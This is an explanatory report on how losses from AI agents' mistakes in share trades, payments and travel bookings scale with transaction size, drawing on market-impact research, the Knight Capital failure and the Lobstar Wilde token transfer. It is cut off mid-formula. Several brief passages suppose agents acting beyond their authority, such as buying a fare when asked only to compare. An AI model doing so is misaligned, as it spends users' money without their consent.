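# Mistakes by AI agents in high-value transactions: how the harm grows with size and how people can step in

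## What happens when an AI agent buys, books or trades, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal a person has set. An agent with access to a payment card can buy a flight to Lisbon, not just list the options as a chatbot would. During 2026, brokers, payment firms and travel companies began opening their systems to agents, and some let agents complete transactions that no person has checked. Mistakes do more harm when agents can act in this way. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) notes that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns and owes what.

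The harm from an AI agent's mistake depends partly on the size of the transaction and partly on whether anyone can step in before the money is gone. Following a single transaction from start to finish makes both easier to see.

### A share order

Robinhood, a US broker, demonstrated its trading agents to the magazine Fortune in September 2026. One of the instructions was "Buy $200 of Ford stock" (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

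That sentence is the instruction. The agent next interprets it by filling in the fields of an order. Some are easy (buy, Ford), but the customer left others open. For example, the customer didn't say whether to place a market order, which takes the best price on offer, or a limit order, which sets the worst price the buyer will accept. Until the agent sends the order, the customer can correct any of these fields at no cost.

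Authorisation comes next, and it has two parts. The first is approval, a person's consent to the specific transaction before the agent carries it out. Robinhood lets the customer decide whether to require this, and its *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told not to ask can place trades without confirmation. The second is an automatic check by the broker's systems that the account holds enough money and that the order falls within any limit the customer has set.

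The order then goes to the market. During market hours, a market order for a heavily traded share usually executes in less than a second, so in practice nobody can cancel it. A limit order to buy below the current price may wait for hours, and the customer can cancel it until a seller takes it.

A stock trade becomes binding when it executes. Settlement, the actual exchange of shares for cash, follows one business day later in the United States. Finality, the point after which the sender alone cannot cancel, therefore comes before settlement, so the day in between is not a grace period. A customer who spots the mistake that evening can sell the shares at the next opening, at whatever price the market then offers, but this is a second trade with its own gain or loss.

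### A flight booking

Suppose someone asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon on the second weekend in May, for under $600. The agent has far more to interpret here, such as whether the weekend starts on Friday evening, whether the price includes a suitcase, and whether the traveller would pay $80 extra for a ticket they could cancel. It also has to search before it can choose, so its decision depends partly on what the travel sites show, accurate or not.

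ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, is a useful model for authorisation. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, and the agent pays with that. When the agent is booking a trip, the review screen is the user's last chance to correct a wrong date free of charge.

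During execution, the card issuer approves the charge and the airline issues the ticket, and one can happen without the other. The money moves between banks over the following days, and the traveller pays the card bill after that.

When the booking becomes final depends on the fare. A traveller can cancel a refundable ticket without anyone's help for weeks, but has at most a short free-cancellation period for a nonrefundable one. So a flight often has a reversal window, a time during which someone can still undo a completed transaction. The agent may have set the length of that window at the interpretation stage, when it picked the cheaper fare.

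### Kinds of mistake

Most mistakes with money fall into one of six kinds:

- Wrong amount or unit: the customer wants $200 of a share and the agent orders 200 shares.
- Wrong item or counterparty: the agent books a hotel in Portland, Maine, for a trip to Portland, Oregon.
- Duplicate: the airline's site times out after charging the card, so the agent buys the seat again.
- Wrong timing: the agent books the right flight for the wrong weekend.
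- Action beyond the user's authority: the user asks for a comparison of fares and the agent buys one.
- Action on false information: the agent buys a share on the strength of a news story that is a year old.

Companies and regulators already warn about several of these problems. Robinhood's disclosures tell customers that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on incomplete or outdated information. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has cautioned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). In travel, 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) lists booking errors and inaccurate confirmations among the limits of such agents. An inaccurate confirmation may not cost the traveller any money at first, but it can leave them without a hotel room on the night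 of their stay.

Mistakes can also occur together. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags without notice. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Who should bear the loss is unsettled. A $5,000 spending limit would have allowed the whole trip. Such limits are good at catching wrong-unit mistakes and some duplicates, but they do little to prevent errors like booking the wrong weekend.

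### What "size" means

The simplest measure of size is the amount, which is the money value of one transaction as the agent sent it. It may differ from what the user intended. If a share costs $12 and a customer wants $200 worth, but the agent buys 200 shares, the amount is $2,400.

Exposure is the most that someone can lose through a transaction or a series of them, and it can be larger than the amount of the transaction. If an agent sells $1,000 of borrowed shares, betting that the price will fall, and the price triples instead, buying the shares back costs $3,000, a loss of $2,000. There is no limit to the possible loss, because the price can keep rising. Some options strategies can also lose more than the original investment. In travel, booking a $150 connecting flight on the wrong day can make a passenger miss a $6,000 cruise.

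How much a loss hurts depends on its share of the owner's wealth, which neither figure shows. A $5,000 mistake takes 1% from someone with $500,000 and everything from someone with $5,000, though the two orders would look identical in a broker's systems.

The last measure is the total across many transactions. One of Robinhood's sample instructions has the agent buy $100 of an imaginary share, ROAR, whenever the price drops by 2% or more in a day. A person would probably take that to mean one purchase on each such day. But if the price opened 2% down and stayed there, an agent that checked it every minute and bought each time could place 390 orders in one US trading session. Those orders would total $39,000, or the whole account if it held less, even though none exceeded $100.

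To compare transactions of different sizes and different risks, it helps to have one number. Expected loss is the error probability multiplied by the loss given error:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that a transaction is mistaken, and *L* is the money lost when a mistaken transaction goes through, minus anything recovered. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight once in every 200 bookings, so *p* is 0.005. If the ticket costs $600 and the airline refunds $100 in taxes, *L* is $500 and the expected loss is 0.005 × $500, or $2.50 per booking. If the fare were refundable for a $40 fee, *L* would be $40 and the expected loss would be 20 cents per booking.

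The amount was $600 in both cases. *L* can be a small fraction of the amount, and with shares it often is. Someone who buys $600 of shares in the wrong company and sells them an hour later may lose a dollar or two, or come out ahead. The $2.50 loss is an average: about one in every 200 travellers loses $500 and the rest lose nothing. Most households can absorb a $500 loss, but if the transaction were the deposit on a house, the average would hide the outcome people worry about.

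### What agents may do with money in late 2026

Brokers have gone furthest in letting agents act alone. Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and in late September it began offering ready-made agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A connected agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a dedicated one. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and require it to seek final approval, but both are optional. They can also set standing instructions, which Robinhood calls Loops, for an agent to check the market each morning or look for trades overnight.

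In its launch post, Robinhood (2026) also promised order previews "when appropriate", an option to approve every credit card purchase and a way to disable an agent instantly. The company warns in its own disclosures that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, which is slightly at odds with the promise that users can disable an agent instantly.

It's hard to tell how much trading these agents do. By late September customers had opened over 150,000 agentic accounts, and Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades. When the latest count was 70,000 accounts, The Information found that customers were mostly experimenting and that some seemed to use their agents more for research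 than for trading.

Other brokers differ in how much they let AI models do. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from customers' accounts since June, within limits the customer sets. Charles Schwab, which is more cautious, described a pilot in October that lets traders connect one AI model to its systems. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that the model may not move client funds.

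Payment firms mostly keep a person involved in agent purchases for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and the product is so far open only to US subscribers on the Pro plan. OpenAI has moved slowly here. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) recorded that its ChatGPT Agent of mid-2025 already needed the user's approval to buy anything, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, Fortune reported in June 2026. But the trend is fairly clearly toward less human approval. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period. Wagman thinks they should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

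Travel companies differ in how much of a booking they leave to an AI agent. Booking.com backs Lola, an assistant that can search, compare and book in one conversation. Lola also handles concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent (2026) in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*. Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings (2026), announced that it plans to invest $100 million in a second venture, Vayo, which launched in private beta in October. Vayo can book an entire trip, according to TTG Italia's *Booking Holdings* (2026). Google's AI Mode now takes hotel bookings in the United States, but the traveller still picks the room and pays with Google Pay, as Sood (2026) explains in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent*.

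By contrast, on 11 November United Airlines banned agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) describes the banned agents as "unauthorized third-party" ones, which suggests that United could still approve some. Amazon also stops outside agents from buying on its site.

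### Older trading algorithms

Software was trading without a person approving each order long before AI agents were. A rule-based trading algorithm follows conditions that programmers wrote in advance, such as selling a set number of shares if the price falls below a certain level. The same inputs always produce the same order. Gong adds that such an algorithm usually runs inside one institution, serves one strategy and is subject to that institution's risk controls.

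A language-model agent acts on instructions written in ordinary language. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions asks for a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain, and the agent has to work out which companies qualify. Quick and colleagues note that generative models sample their outputs from probability distributions, so the same request can produce different results on different days. This makes an agent harder to test in advance than an algorithm. The agent's owner may well be a private customer with no risk department.

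The record of older trading algorithms still matters because they differ from AI agents mainly at the interpretation stage. An exchange executes an order in the same way, and the trade becomes final just as fast, whether a fixed rule or a language model produced it. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The software did not use a language model, but an AI agent with the same access and limits could do the same damage.

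The older cases are therefore good evidence about *L*, the loss once a mistaken order has gone out, and about which controls work at high speed. They are poor evidence about *p* because a rule-based algorithm doesn't have to interpret its owner's intentions, so its record shows almost nothing about how often a language model misinterprets them.

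## Why does the harm from a mistake grow with the size of the transaction?

Some mistakes cost a fixed percentage of the transaction, so the harm grows in proportion to the amount. The harm from others grows faster, either because a large order moves the price against whoever placed it or because the loss takes most of what the owner has. The cost of some other mistakes has little to do with the amount the user intended, as in a widely reported loss by an AI agent in February 2026.

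### Losses in proportion to the amount

Suppose an agent exchanges dollars for euros at a rate 2% worse than the best one available. The mistake costs $2 on a $100 transfer and $2,000 on a $100,000 transfer. If *k* is the fraction lost and *A* is the amount, then

*L* = *k* × *A*

and the expected loss is *p* × *k* × *A*. As long as the agent is equally likely to err at every size, a transaction 100 times larger has an expected loss 100 times larger.

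Buying the wrong share works in roughly the same way, except that the owner can also make money from the mistake. If a share's price typically moves 2% in a day, an owner who finds the mistake a day later will usually be up or down by about $12 on a $600 purchase and $1,200 on a $60,000 one. Over many such mistakes the gains and losses largely cancel, so the average loss is small, mostly the cost of trading twice. A larger purchase mainly increases how much the owner could lose on a single mistake.

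If harm grows in proportion to the size of the transaction, one mistake on $100,000 costs the same as a hundred mistakes on $1,000. This is a useful baseline because it assumes that large transactions aren't especially dangerous.

### Market impact

Large trades lose a larger percentage because of market impact, which is the price movement that an order itself causes against the person who placed it. At any moment, sellers offer only a limited number of shares at the lowest asking price. Someone buying $200 of Ford needs a tiny part of them, but someone buying $100 million of a company's shares will use them up and have to pay the next-lowest price, then the one after that.

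Measurements from many markets agree fairly closely on how fast this happens. Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2018), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, give the relation, which researchers call the square-root law, as

relative price move = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q* ÷ *V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the share's daily trading volume, *σ* is its daily volatility and *Y* is a constant close to 1. An "order" means all the trading that follows from a single decision, which large investors usually split into many pieces and execute gradually.

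Take a share with a volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $1 billion, and set *Y* to 1:

| Order | Part of the day's volume | Price move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.06% | $632 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.20% | $20,000 |
| $100 million | 10% | 0.63% | $632,000 |

The largest order is 100 times the size of the smallest but costs 1,000 times as much, because it moves the price 10 times as far (the square root of 100) and the buyer pays that worse price on 100 times as much money. In general, the cost grows as the size to the power 1.5. The last column is calculated as if the whole order traded at the final price. In practice, the early pieces trade before the price has moved far, so the cost is about two-thirds of the figures shown, but the ratio of 1,000 stays the same.

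Impact cost grows with the size of a trade, and this does the most harm when the agent gets the size itself wrong. If an agent confuses units and places a buy order for $100 million instead of $1 million, the impact cost rises from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The owner then has to sell the unwanted shares, which costs about as much again if the price has returned to its starting point by then.

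Tóth and colleagues explain the square root by how much volume is on offer at each price. They argue that very little is on offer close to the current price, because the price moves constantly and each move uses up the orders in its path. Further away, the volume on offer rises roughly in proportion to the distance. If *b* is the slope of that rise, pushing the price up by Δ uses up a volume of sell orders equal to the area of a triangle, ½*b*Δ². Setting this equal to the order size *Q* gives Δ = √(2*Q* ÷ *b*), so an order must be four times as big to move the price twice as far. They admit that this version of the argument is naive, since the price moves by much more than Δ on its own while a real order executes. They therefore also tested the idea in a simulated market, which supported it.

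Costs rise faster in the economist Albert Kyle's classic model of market impact, where the price move is directly proportional to the size of the order, so an order 100 times as large would cost 10,000 times as much. The data favour the square-root law, because the earlier studies that Tóth and colleagues list find that the price move grows with order size raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.7. That exponent is 0.5 in the square-root law and 1 in Kyle's model. At the ends of the range in the studies, an order 100 times as large would cost about 630 or 2,500 times as much.

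Records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange have since narrowed the estimate of the exponent to 0.5, within statistical error, both for individual stocks and for individual traders. The records cover every trading account and every liquid stock over eight years. This is very strong evidence, though it comes from one exchange.

A smaller American test had a similar result. Using 178 trading days of data on Apple shares, Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square-root curve fitted the average price moves far better than a straight line. The estimate of *Y* was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for combining different traders' orders. If other shares are similar, the costs in the table are somewhat too high, but they still differ by a factor of 1,000 because *Y* cancels out when comparing two orders.

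The square-root law breaks down for very small and very large orders. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018, *Co-impact*) examined 7.7 million orders that institutional investors placed in US shares between 2007 and 2010. The law held reasonably well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, so the smallest and largest orders in the table are at the edges of that range. Between 0.01% and 0.1%, the impact was closer to proportional to order size. Below 0.01%, it levelled off at a small positive value instead of falling to zero. Bucci and colleagues attribute this to other investors trading in the same direction on the same day.

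For orders above 10% of daily volume, the impact seemed to flatten or even fall. Bucci and colleagues think this most likely reflects investors picking their moment, for example by buying more when the price is already dropping. A malfunctioning agent doesn't time its orders this way, so the flattening probably wouldn't limit the harm from an enormous order sent by mistake.

Most private customers' orders are too small to noticeably move the price of a heavily traded share, but they can move the price of shares in little-known companies, like those in Robinhood's sample portfolio. If one of those companies trades $500,000 a day with a volatility of 5%, a $500 order moves the price by about 0.16%, which costs the customer 79 cents. A $50,000 order moves it by 1.6%, which costs $790.

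### Orders that arrive all at once

The square-root law has no term for speed, and speed probably matters a lot for mistakes. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared five crashes with the predictions of a different impact formula, which doesn't include speed either:

| Event | Sales as a percentage of average daily volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
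| 1929 crash | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| 1987 crash | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| George Soros's sales, 1987 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, 2008 | 28% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

The formula's predictions were proportionally furthest off for Soros's sales and the flash crash, and in both cases the selling was unusually fast. In the flash crash, prices fell more than eight times as far as predicted. In 1929 there were efforts to spread forced sales over several weeks, and prices fell by about half as much as predicted. This fits the idea that fast selling does more damage, but five cases are too few to confirm it, and the crashes differed in other ways. In 1929, for instance, some buyers were holding back cash in the hope that prices would fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva say only that rapid execution may have magnified the impact.

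Software tends to execute a mistaken order quickly, because an agent that doesn't know the order is wrong has no reason to slow down. Tóth and colleagues estimate that the volume available to trade immediately is about a thousandth of what trades in a day. For the share in the earlier example, that would be around $1 million, so a $100 million market order sent all at once would need 100 times the volume available.

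The worst recent case of market impact involved a person, not an AI agent. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) describes how a cryptocurrency user swapped $50.4 million of one token for another on 12 March and received about $36,000 worth. The final step went through an automated pool holding around $73,000. Such pools hold roughly equal values of two tokens, so this one had only about $36,500 of the token the user wanted. Once that was nearly gone, each extra dollar bought almost nothing. Software faults had steered the order toward this pool, but the user would have lost about 90% even without them, because the best earlier quotes, which the system wrongly rejected, were for only $5–6 million.

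### Share of the owner's wealth

Market impact affects how many dollars someone loses. How much those dollars matter depends on how many the person has left.

Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which treats a person's wellbeing as the logarithm of their wealth. Each halving of wealth then hurts equally, whether it is from $1 million to $500,000 or from $10,000 to $5,000. For someone with wealth *W* who loses *L*, the harm is

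ln(*W*) − ln(*W* − *L*)

For a person with $10,000, losing $100 comes to 0.01005 and losing $5,000 comes to 0.693. The larger loss is 50 times the money but hurts about 69 times as much. The gap widens quickly as the person approaches ruin:

| Loss from $10,000 | Money lost, relative to $100 | Harm, relative to losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 10.5 |
| $5,000 | 50 | 69 |
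| $9,000 | 90 | 229 |
| $9,900 | 99 | 458 |

For someone with $1 million, though, losing $5,000 is almost exactly 50 times as bad as losing $100, so the harm is roughly proportional to the amount lost. It grows noticeably faster than that only when one mistake can take a sizeable part of what a person owns.

Logarithmic utility also measures the extra harm of a large loss, which expected loss leaves out. A 2% chance of losing $5,000 has an expected loss of $100, but under logarithmic utility, the person with $10,000 should mind that risk as much as a certain loss of about $138.

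The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and some people are more cautious than it implies while others are less. It's also easy to use the wrong figure for *W*. A 25-year-old with $10,000 in a brokerage account and a secure salary can earn the money back, while a retired person with the same $10,000 may not be able to, so the younger person is in effect richer than their account balance. The formula also gives infinite harm for losing everything, which is absurd if "everything" means a small trading account, but less absurd if it includes next month's rent.

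### Leverage and options

Leverage means trading with borrowed money. US rules let an investor open a position in shares worth up to twice their own money. Someone with $10,000 who buys $20,000 of shares loses $2,000 if the price falls by 10%, which is 20% of what they had. If an agent picked the wrong share, the mistake therefore does twice the damage it would have done without borrowing. The loss is still proportional to the price move, but a much smaller fall is enough to leave the investor at a level of wealth where each further dollar lost hurts more, and a 50% fall wipes out all their money.

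With options, the loss can jump even when the order looks the same size. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, up to a certain date. The put's seller collects a fee, the premium, and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer decides to sell.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, use the example of a bull put spread, which makes money as long as the share price doesn't fall much. The investor sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95 as protection. The first put's premium exceeds the second's cost by $1 per share, so the investor keeps $100 on 100 shares. If the share price ends below $95, the investor must buy 100 shares at $100 each but can sell them at $95, losing $500. The $100 already collected reduces the maximum loss to $400.

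Suppose an agent leaves out the protective put. If the shares become worthless, the investor pays $10,000 for them and has only the $100 to offset the cost. The loss is $9,900, about 25 times as much as before.

Neither the customer nor the agent may notice the mistake for a while. As long as the share stays above $95, the position without protection does slightly better than the one with it, because the investor saves the cost of the second put. The direction of the bet and the number of shares are the same in both, so someone glancing at the order could easily miss the difference.

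Selling calls can be even worse. A call gives its buyer the right to buy shares at the strike price, so selling one without owning the shares carries the same unlimited risk as selling borrowed shares. Wang and Saxena describe a human-run fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. After the price spiked 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and they might owe their broker more money.

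### Losses to other people

A mistaken order can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the agent or its owner. If it moves the price, it affects everyone else who trades before the price recovers.

The $100 million purchase in the earlier example raises the price by 0.63%. A bystander who buys $10,000 of the same share at the peak overpays by about $63, and the seller gains the same amount. So for ordinary trades, much of the harm is a transfer from one bystander to another. The harm also grows more slowly than the order, since an order 100 times as large moves the price only 10 times as far.

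The harm is greater when a falling price forces people to sell. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares must keep a minimum of their own money in the account, and if the price drops too far, their brokers can sell the shares. Those sales push the price down further. Kyle and Obizhaeva attribute much of the 1929 crash to this kind of forced selling.

The Société Générale case shows how far the effects might spread. In January 2008 the French bank quietly sold billions of euros of stock-index futures that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up without permission. The market fell by 9.4%, and the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates by three-quarters of a percentage point in response to the wider plunge in share prices. Kyle told the Robert H. Smith School of Business that regulators could have estimated the drop in advance, and he linked the sales to the rate cut. He may be right,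 but a financial crisis was already under way, so it's hard to know how much of the fall the bank caused.

The effects of smaller errors usually pass quickly. In May 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader's mistaken order briefly sent European shares down. Prices also recovered within minutes in the 2010 flash crash, but the recovery didn't help anyone who had sold at the bottom.

One customer's agent buying $200 of Ford stock can't cause anything like this. But Bucci and colleagues found that the effect on price depends on the total of everyone's orders, not on how many investors placed them. Many agents making the same mistake at once could therefore move a price as much as one large institution.

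### How a $300 tip became $441,000

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an experimental AI agent called Lobstar Wilde. He gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and the freedom to trade. Strangers then created a token in its honour, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X, usually with a rude remark.

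One of these people asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in the Solana cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent all of its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52 million.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Hours earlier, the agent's session had crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit. The agent's software normally saves important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up its tipping habit again from these, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for the man with the uncle, checked its balance only afterward, and mistook the whole balance for what it had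 just bought.

Other accounts differ. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the loss to the agent misreading the donation request. According to ForkLog, the agent posted that it had meant to send $4, but that amount matches neither the 4 SOL in the request nor the $300 purchase in Pash's account. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* mentions that some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

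Pash's version is the most convincing of these because it explains, much better than a misread request does, why the agent sent everything it had. But Pash isn't a neutral witness. The story brought the agent a lot of attention, and every trade in the token paid fees into its wallet. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day.

It's hard to say how much the mistake cost. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, SolanaFloor and the OECD at $441,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. These are all paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, about 9% of $441,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers. Pash couldn't have sold them quickly for the full amount either, so $441,000 overstates the immediate loss. But the attention then drove up the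 price, and the same tokens were later worth almost $550,000 on paper.

Whichever figure is right, the loss depended on what was in the wallet, not on the intended size of the transfer. If Pash's explanation is correct, the agent would have sent the same 52 million tokens whether the man had asked for 1 SOL or 10. Pash had put in $50,000 and presumably thought that was the most the experiment could lose, but strangers had since added tokens with a paper value almost nine times as large.

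Wrong-unit mistakes can also cause harm out of proportion to the size of the intended transaction. If an agent buys 200 shares instead of $200 worth, the damage depends on the share price. At $700 a share, it would spend $140,000, provided the account holds that much.

### Flat and capped losses

Some mistakes do about the same harm whatever the size of the transaction. If an airline charges $40 to cancel a refundable ticket, booking the wrong flight costs $40 whether the fare was $150 or $3,000. An agent that books the wrong weekend makes the traveller miss a friend's wedding, however much the ticket cost. Sorting out a wrong order may take an hour on the phone even if the item was cheap.

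Often a mistake has a flat part and a proportional part, so that

*L* = *F* + *k* × *A*

where *F* is the fixed cost. Suppose *F* is $40 and *k* is 2%. A mistake on a $100 purchase then costs $42, and one on a $10,000 purchase costs $240. The amount is 100 times larger, but the harm is less than six times larger. For small purchases, nearly all the harm is in the fixed part, and a rule that looks only at the amount will treat these mistakes as more trivial than they are.

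Other losses grow with size only up to a limit. Someone who buys shares with their own money can lose no more than they paid. The buyer of an option can lose only the premium, so buying a call for $200 risks $200. The potential loss from selling the same call uncovered has no limit, which is why the direction of an options trade matters so much. If an account holds $500 and can't borrow or sell short, the direct loss can't exceed $500, even if the agent tries to spend $50,000.

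Capping one person's loss can leave someone else to bear the rest. If an agent trades with borrowed money and the account falls below zero, a customer who has no other assets can't pay the difference, so the broker has to absorb it.

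## When do many small transactions do as much harm as one large one?

A cap on each transaction protects an agent's owner from one large mistake, but not from a small one that repeats. Suppose an agent orders a $20 bag of cat litter and the shop's site never confirms the order, so the agent tries again every minute. Over an eight-hour night it places 480 orders and spends $9,600. If the shop takes back the spare bags for a fee of $5 each, the owner loses about $2,400.

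For a run of mistakes like this,

loss before a stop = transactions per minute × average loss on each × minutes until stopped

In this example, the loss is 1 × $5 × 480, or $2,400. Halving any of these three factors halves the loss. Small orders can therefore do as much harm as one large order if they come fast enough or go unnoticed for long enough.

In normal use, the average loss per transaction, *p* × *L*, is small because most transactions go through correctly. During a malfunction, *p* can be close to 1. If an agent makes mistakes at random on one transaction in 200, its owner can expect about five in every 1,000 and plan for them. If a single bug causes all the mistakes, the agent may work perfectly for months and then make hundreds of mistakes in one night. The long-run average could be the same in both cases, but the bug can empty the account before the owner notices.

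### Limits on totals and speed

With a per-transaction limit of $100, an agent that places ten orders a minute can spend $60,000 in an hour. An agent can also get past the limit without malfunctioning. If its owner tells it to buy $5,000 of shares, it can place 50 orders of $100.

A cumulative limit caps the total over a period, such as a day. A $1,000 limit would stop the faster agent after a minute, however it divided up its orders. A rate limit caps the number of transactions in a given time. At one order a minute, the same agent could spend at most $6,000 in an hour, so a person would have more time to notice. But a rate limit isn't enough alone, because the spending continues until somebody notices.

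US brokers must use all these kinds of limits. Under the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a total credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like duplicates, or that are too large individually or when added up over a short period. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at a broker that broke this rule.

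### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part.

Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so far and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

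From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first warnings were automatic emails that an internal system began sending staff at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch. They mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

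When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges for customers whose orders it had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let most of them through.

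Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, but those 212 orders had nothing wrong with them. The router generated the extra orders itself, and no control compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The unexplained shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

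Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because those servers also still had the old Power Peg code, which then began handling their orders.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on them. Within days, investors put in about $400 million to rescue the firm. In December it agreed to sell itself to a rival, Getco, and the merger closed in July 2013. Three months later the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, in the first case under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

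In the formula, 4 million trades in 45 minutes is about 89,000 a minute, and $460 million spread over 4 million trades is $115 each:

89,000 × $115 × 45 ≈ $460 million

That is about $10 million a minute, so stopping the router after five minutes would have cut the loss to around $51 million, and probably less. Knight was trading the same stocks repeatedly, and under the square-root law the cost of market impact grows as the size of the trade to the power 1.5. If Knight's losses grew that way at a steady rate of trading, the first five minutes would have cost about $17 million. The failed fix also sped up the trading partway through, which makes the early minutes a still smaller share of the loss. The formula uses an average loss per minute, which leaves out both effects, so it understates the benefit of stopping early.

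The $2 million limit would have worked well if it had been able to block orders. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have reached the limit within seconds even if they grew more slowly at first. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

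The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented this. Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. It fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### When agents make the same mistake

All of Knight's orders came from one firm, which could have added them up. Small mistakes can also accumulate across agents with different owners, and then no single owner's limit applies to the total.

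If agents make unrelated mistakes, these partly cancel out, because some agents buy when they should sell and others do the opposite. Mistakes that agents share don't cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this as

variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

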